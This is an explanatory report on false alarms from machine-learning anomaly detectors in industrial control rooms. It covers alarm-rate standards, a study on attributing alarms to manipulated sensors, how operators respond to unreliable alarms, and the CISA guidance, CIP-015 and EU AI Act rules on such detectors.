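The displays didn't help them find the cause either. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the lack of a process overview among the failings, along with poor maintenance and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. Each screen covered one part of the plant. The valve's status looked normal, so an operator could have discovered the blockage only by noticing that liquid was entering the column and none was leaving. The same mass balance reveals a frozen level sensor in a water tank.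 HSE recommended that overview displays include such balances where appropriate.

The storm had already pushed much of the refinery out of normal operation, so a detector trained on ordinary days would probably have raised alarms all morning. It might also have flagged the inconsistency between the flows and the valve status, but operators would have received that useful alarm along with the other 275.

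### How many alarms one person can handle

EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 have since become the usual references for alarm rates. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, first published in 1999. ISA-18.2 is a standard that the International Society of Automation published in 2009 and revised in 2016. The two set nearly the same limits for normal operation.

| Average alarms per operator | Per hour | Assessment |
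|---|---|---|
| More than one a minute | over 60 | Very likely unacceptable (EEMUA) |
| One every two minutes | 30 | Likely to be too demanding (EEMUA) |
| One every five minutes | 12 | Manageable (EEMUA), the most that is manageable (ISA) |
| One every ten minutes | 6 | Very likely acceptable (both) |

Averages can hide short bursts, so ISA-18.2 also defines an alarm flood, which begins when one operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes. It recommends that a control room spend less than 1% of its time in a flood. If the two operators at Milford Haven shared the alarms equally, each received about 125 in ten minutes. The standard also suggests that about 5% of alarms be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. All these figures are rules of thumb. For example, an operator who needs 20 minutes to investigate each alarm can't handle six an hour.

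A detector's false-alarm rate per reading can be converted into the same unit:

false alarms per operator per hour = N × 3,600 × p / c

N detectors send their alarms to one operator, and each detector checks one reading a second. The false-alarm rate per reading is p, and the software merges an average of c false flags into each alarm.

Suppose a plant has six stages like SWaT, each with its own detector. With p = 0.1% and c = 3, the operator gets 6 × 3,600 × 0.001 / 3 = 7.2 false alarms an hour. That is already over the limit of six, and the plant's ordinary alarms come on top. If those take up four of the six, the detectors may add only two. The false-alarm rate must then be no higher than

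p = (2 × 3) / (6 × 3,600) = 0.028%

or one normal reading in 3,600. An operator responsible for ten such plants would need detectors ten times better, even if the ordinary alarms stayed at four an hour.

Published detectors are often far from this. On SWaT, DAICS needed 6.6 interventions an hour, which is more than one person's allowance. Even with its repaired threshold, NSIBF would produce 119 false flags an hour, or 40 alarms an hour if c is 3.

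### What makes an alarm usable

ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. The message "tank 1 will overflow in three minutes, close the inlet valve" meets this definition, but "the anomaly score is 4.2" doesn't, because the operator doesn't know what to do about it. Under EEMUA 191, every alarm should similarly have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out.

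Many of a learned detector's findings are useful but not urgent. SWaT's slowing inlet valve needed a mechanic, and a forecast that a generator will fail in 30 days belongs in the maintenance schedule. A plant could send these findings to an engineer as a daily list, much as airlines send unusual flights to analysts, and reserve the operator's screen for urgent cases with a clear response. This would remove most of the false alarms from the control room, but an engineer might not see a fault that needs action within minutes until the next morning. Engineers would have to decide in advance which findings are urgent. This is easier when readings break a physical rule than when the detector gives only a high anomaly score.

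### Whether software can name the manipulated sensor

Operators can act on an alarm more easily if it shows which sensor or valve to check. Attribution methods estimate how much each channel contributed to an alarm. At the NDSS security conference in 2024, Fung, Zeng and Bauer presented *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, which tested how often these methods identify the right channel. Earlier studies had reported good results, but one had checked only ten attacks and another only two.

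The new study covered 156 manipulations of single channels: 43 from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 that the researchers created in a simulated chemical plant. If an attack changed several channels at once, each counted separately. The team trained five kinds of detector. The simplest attribution method ranks the channels by forecast error at the moment of the alarm. The table shows how often the manipulated channel ranked near the top, counting only the manipulations that each detector flagged.

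| Detector | Ranked first | In the first five | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| PASAD (distance from the usual signal pattern) | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU network | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM network | 24% | 55% | 66% |

Even the best detector usually ranked the wrong channel first. Autoregression and PASAD probably did worst because they model each channel separately. When one sensor is falsified and the rest of the plant reacts, they treat the reactions as anomalies too.

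The team also adapted eight more elaborate attribution methods from other fields. Some change the input slightly and measure the effect on the forecast, while others calculate the effect from the network's internal weights. With all three neural networks, the three most promising of the eight methods did worse than the simple ranking at the moment of the alarm.

### The effect of the alarm's timing

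Attribution often failed because of when the alarm came. The neural networks use the last 50 readings as input. If the alarm comes a few seconds into an attack, nearly all of those readings are normal, so an attribution method has little abnormal data to use. If it comes minutes later, many other channels have reacted to the attack and also look abnormal.

One SWaT attack raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which made the reverse-osmosis stage shut down. The false reading alone didn't trigger an alarm from the GRU network, which raised one more than 100 seconds later, when the shutdown had disturbed other channels. By then the original sensor was hard to pick out.

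In most of the tests, attribution worked best when the alarm came between 50 and 99 readings into the attack. Only about 10% of the neural networks' detections came in this period, while nearly half came earlier and the rest later.

Fung and colleagues then repeated the attribution with an input window that began exactly when the attack did. LEMNA, one of the more elaborate methods, improved the most. With the convolutional network, the manipulated channel's average position rose from about a quarter of the way down LEMNA's list to about a ninth, or from roughly 13th to 6th place on a plant with 51 channels. LEMNA did just as well on attacks that the detector had missed.

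An operator can't use this window during an attack because nobody yet knows when the attack began. Afterwards, an investigator can try several starting times with data from the historian, so these methods are better suited to investigation than to immediate response.

For live use, the best option was a weighted combination of the simple ranking, LEMNA and one other method. For pumps and valves, it gave more weight to the elaborate methods, which often did better there than the simple ranking. The combination worked best between 25 and 50 seconds after the alarm, so software could raise the alarm immediately and add a list of suspect channels half a minute later. That delay is usually acceptable in a water plant but would be too long for the flight controls of an A330.

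Small manipulations remained hard to attribute, as did changes to equipment that is either on or off. LEMNA also did much worse when an attack changed several channels together, as a careful attacker might do.

### How operators respond to frequent false alarms

Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate, from 1 to 5, the usefulness of a list of channels that an attacker might have manipulated. A list of ten channels that omits the manipulated one in 5% of attacks got an average rating of 4.3. The average fell to 1.6 when the list omitted it in 40% of attacks. A list of all 34 channels in the example, which always includes the manipulated one, got only 2.4.

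The best combination of methods roughly matched the survey's middle error rates. At those rates, the respondents found the list moderately useful only if it had 20 of the 34 channels. Three of the seven respondents complained that false alarms already sent operators on "wild goose chases", and two said that operators would be unlikely to trust a model that is often wrong. Seven people are too few to represent the industry, but their answers fit what experiments have found.

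In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten participants roughly matched the share of alarms they responded to with the share that were true. They didn't know which alarms were true, so when they responded less often, they also ignored real ones. One detector in ESA's benchmark raised 19 false alarms for each correct one. An operator who behaved like these participants would ignore 95% of such a detector's alarms.

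Experienced staff don't always react like this. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, 2009) studied 495 warnings of possible collisions at US air traffic control centres. About 45% of the warnings were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. They had often acted before the alert came.

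The difference is probably that a controller can check a warning against the radar screen within seconds, while an operator who gets an unexplained anomaly score may need to examine dozens of channels or drive to a pumping station. False alarms are therefore more tolerable if they are quick to check. A physical rule or a short, accurate list of suspects may increase trust more than a small gain in precision would.

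Operators can also trust a detector too much. If it has been right for months, they may stop looking at the process themselves and miss any fault it doesn't flag.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The US agency CISA and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all, discuss both problems in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is their term for equipment that controls physical processes. They warn that false alarms can cause needless shutdowns and distract operators into further mistakes, and that relying on AI can erode the skills needed to run a plant by hand.

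The agencies tell operators to consider first whether an established method would work. If they choose AI, they should test it away from the running plant and find the conditions in which it fails. They should also compare the number of false alarms with the base rate of real events. This comparison is useful because it exposes detectors that look accurate only on a testbed where attacks are frequent.

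Staff should learn to check the detector's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. The guidance recommends keeping a human involved in critical decisions and being cautious with AI that controls equipment directly. It also says that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

CISA and its partners ask plants to set thresholds at which they return to non-AI systems, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails. They also suggest that as a plant gains experience, its software safety thresholds can shift from set points to anomaly detection. It would be safer to keep the fixed limits and add a detector, because on SWaT, in satellite control rooms and at airlines, learned detectors missed events that simple rules caught.

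The guidance is voluntary. Its one example of an alarm requirement comes from a fictional assessment of a generator, which requires erroneous alarms to be "rare" and actionable but sets no number for "rare".

### The US electricity standard on network monitoring

CIP-015 is mandatory, but it applies to large electricity systems, not water utilities, and covers network traffic rather than process readings. Earlier US rules focused on keeping intruders out of a protected network, which left a gap in protection against anyone already inside, including a supplier or employee with legitimate access.

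The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the first version in 2025. It requires utilities to have processes to detect and evaluate anomalous activity inside these networks, keep the related data, and protect that data from tampering, according to FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025). FERC had asked for rules that let utilities choose how to identify anomalies "with a high level of confidence". A utility can use a learned detector or fixed rules.

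FERC approved a second version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026. It extends monitoring to systems that control electronic and physical access, such as firewalls and door-access servers, because an intruder could enter the protected network through them. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) gives the schedule:

- **1 October 2028:** the first version applies to control centres and their backups.
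- **1 October 2029:** the second version replaces it and adds the access systems of those centres.
- **1 October 2030:** monitoring extends to the remaining medium-impact systems with outside network connections, such as those at some substations and power stations.
- **1 October 2031:** the access systems at those sites follow.

Dragos, which sells monitoring products, reports that only 46% of the industrial sites it assessed had adequate network monitoring. Many utilities may therefore have a lot of monitoring to install.

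Like Product A in the 2017 exercise on SWaT, this monitoring could detect an intruder's machine but not a valve turned by hand. The standard sets no limit on false alarms, and utilities will have to find staff to evaluate them.

### The EU AI Act and the purpose of a detector

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classifies AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. It lists water pressure monitoring systems as one example.

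The same recital says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. This distinction is hard to apply to detectors that read process data, because they usually can't distinguish an attack from an equipment fault. A company could sell the same software as a safety monitor, which would be high-risk, or solely as an attack detector, which would not be. The classification depends on the intended purpose stated in the company's documents and marketing. A utility that buys the cybersecurity version should be careful about relying on it to prevent overflows.

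The maker of a high-risk detector must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, record its operation and state its accuracy in the instructions. The detector must also resist errors and tampering, including attacks on its training data. Its design must let people understand its limits, override it and stop it. The utility must monitor the detector, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained staff with the authority to override and stop it. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but doesn't prescribe a particular fallback.

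These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law, such as machinery. A detector already on the market by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Many detectors need retraining often, and it isn't obvious when retraining would count as such a change.

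### What the rules leave unmeasured

| | Detector | Operators | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance (voluntary) | Test before use, know its error rates, watch for drift | Check its output, keep manual skills | Set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems |
| CIP-015 (from October 2028) | Detect unusual network activity, keep and protect the data | Evaluate what it finds | No requirement |
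| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Control training data, state accuracy, keep records | Trained staff who can override or stop it | Backup plans suggested |

None of the three sets a maximum number of false alarms per operator or a minimum share of faults that a detector must catch. Setting the same numbers for every plant would make little sense, because a missed fault does far more damage at a refinery than at a small pumping station. But without any figure, a maker can give its detector's F1 score on SWaT as its accuracy, and a buyer learns almost nothing about the alarms to expect.

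The alarm standards give a figure for workload but don't measure whether the alarms are right. A detector that never raises an alarm would meet every limit in EEMUA 191, and so would a plant where attackers had disabled the alarm logic, as happened to one victim in 2026.

The rules also don't require anyone to measure how long operators take to reach the correct action after an alarm. A plant could measure this on a training simulator. Its engineers would shut a valve that the display shows as open, keep other alarms at their usual rate, and time how long the operators take to find the fault. They would then repeat the test with the detector switched on, using a different valve or another crew so that the operators don't already know the answer. If the operators are no faster, or the extra alarms slow them down, the detector is not ready for the control room, even if its F1 score is high.
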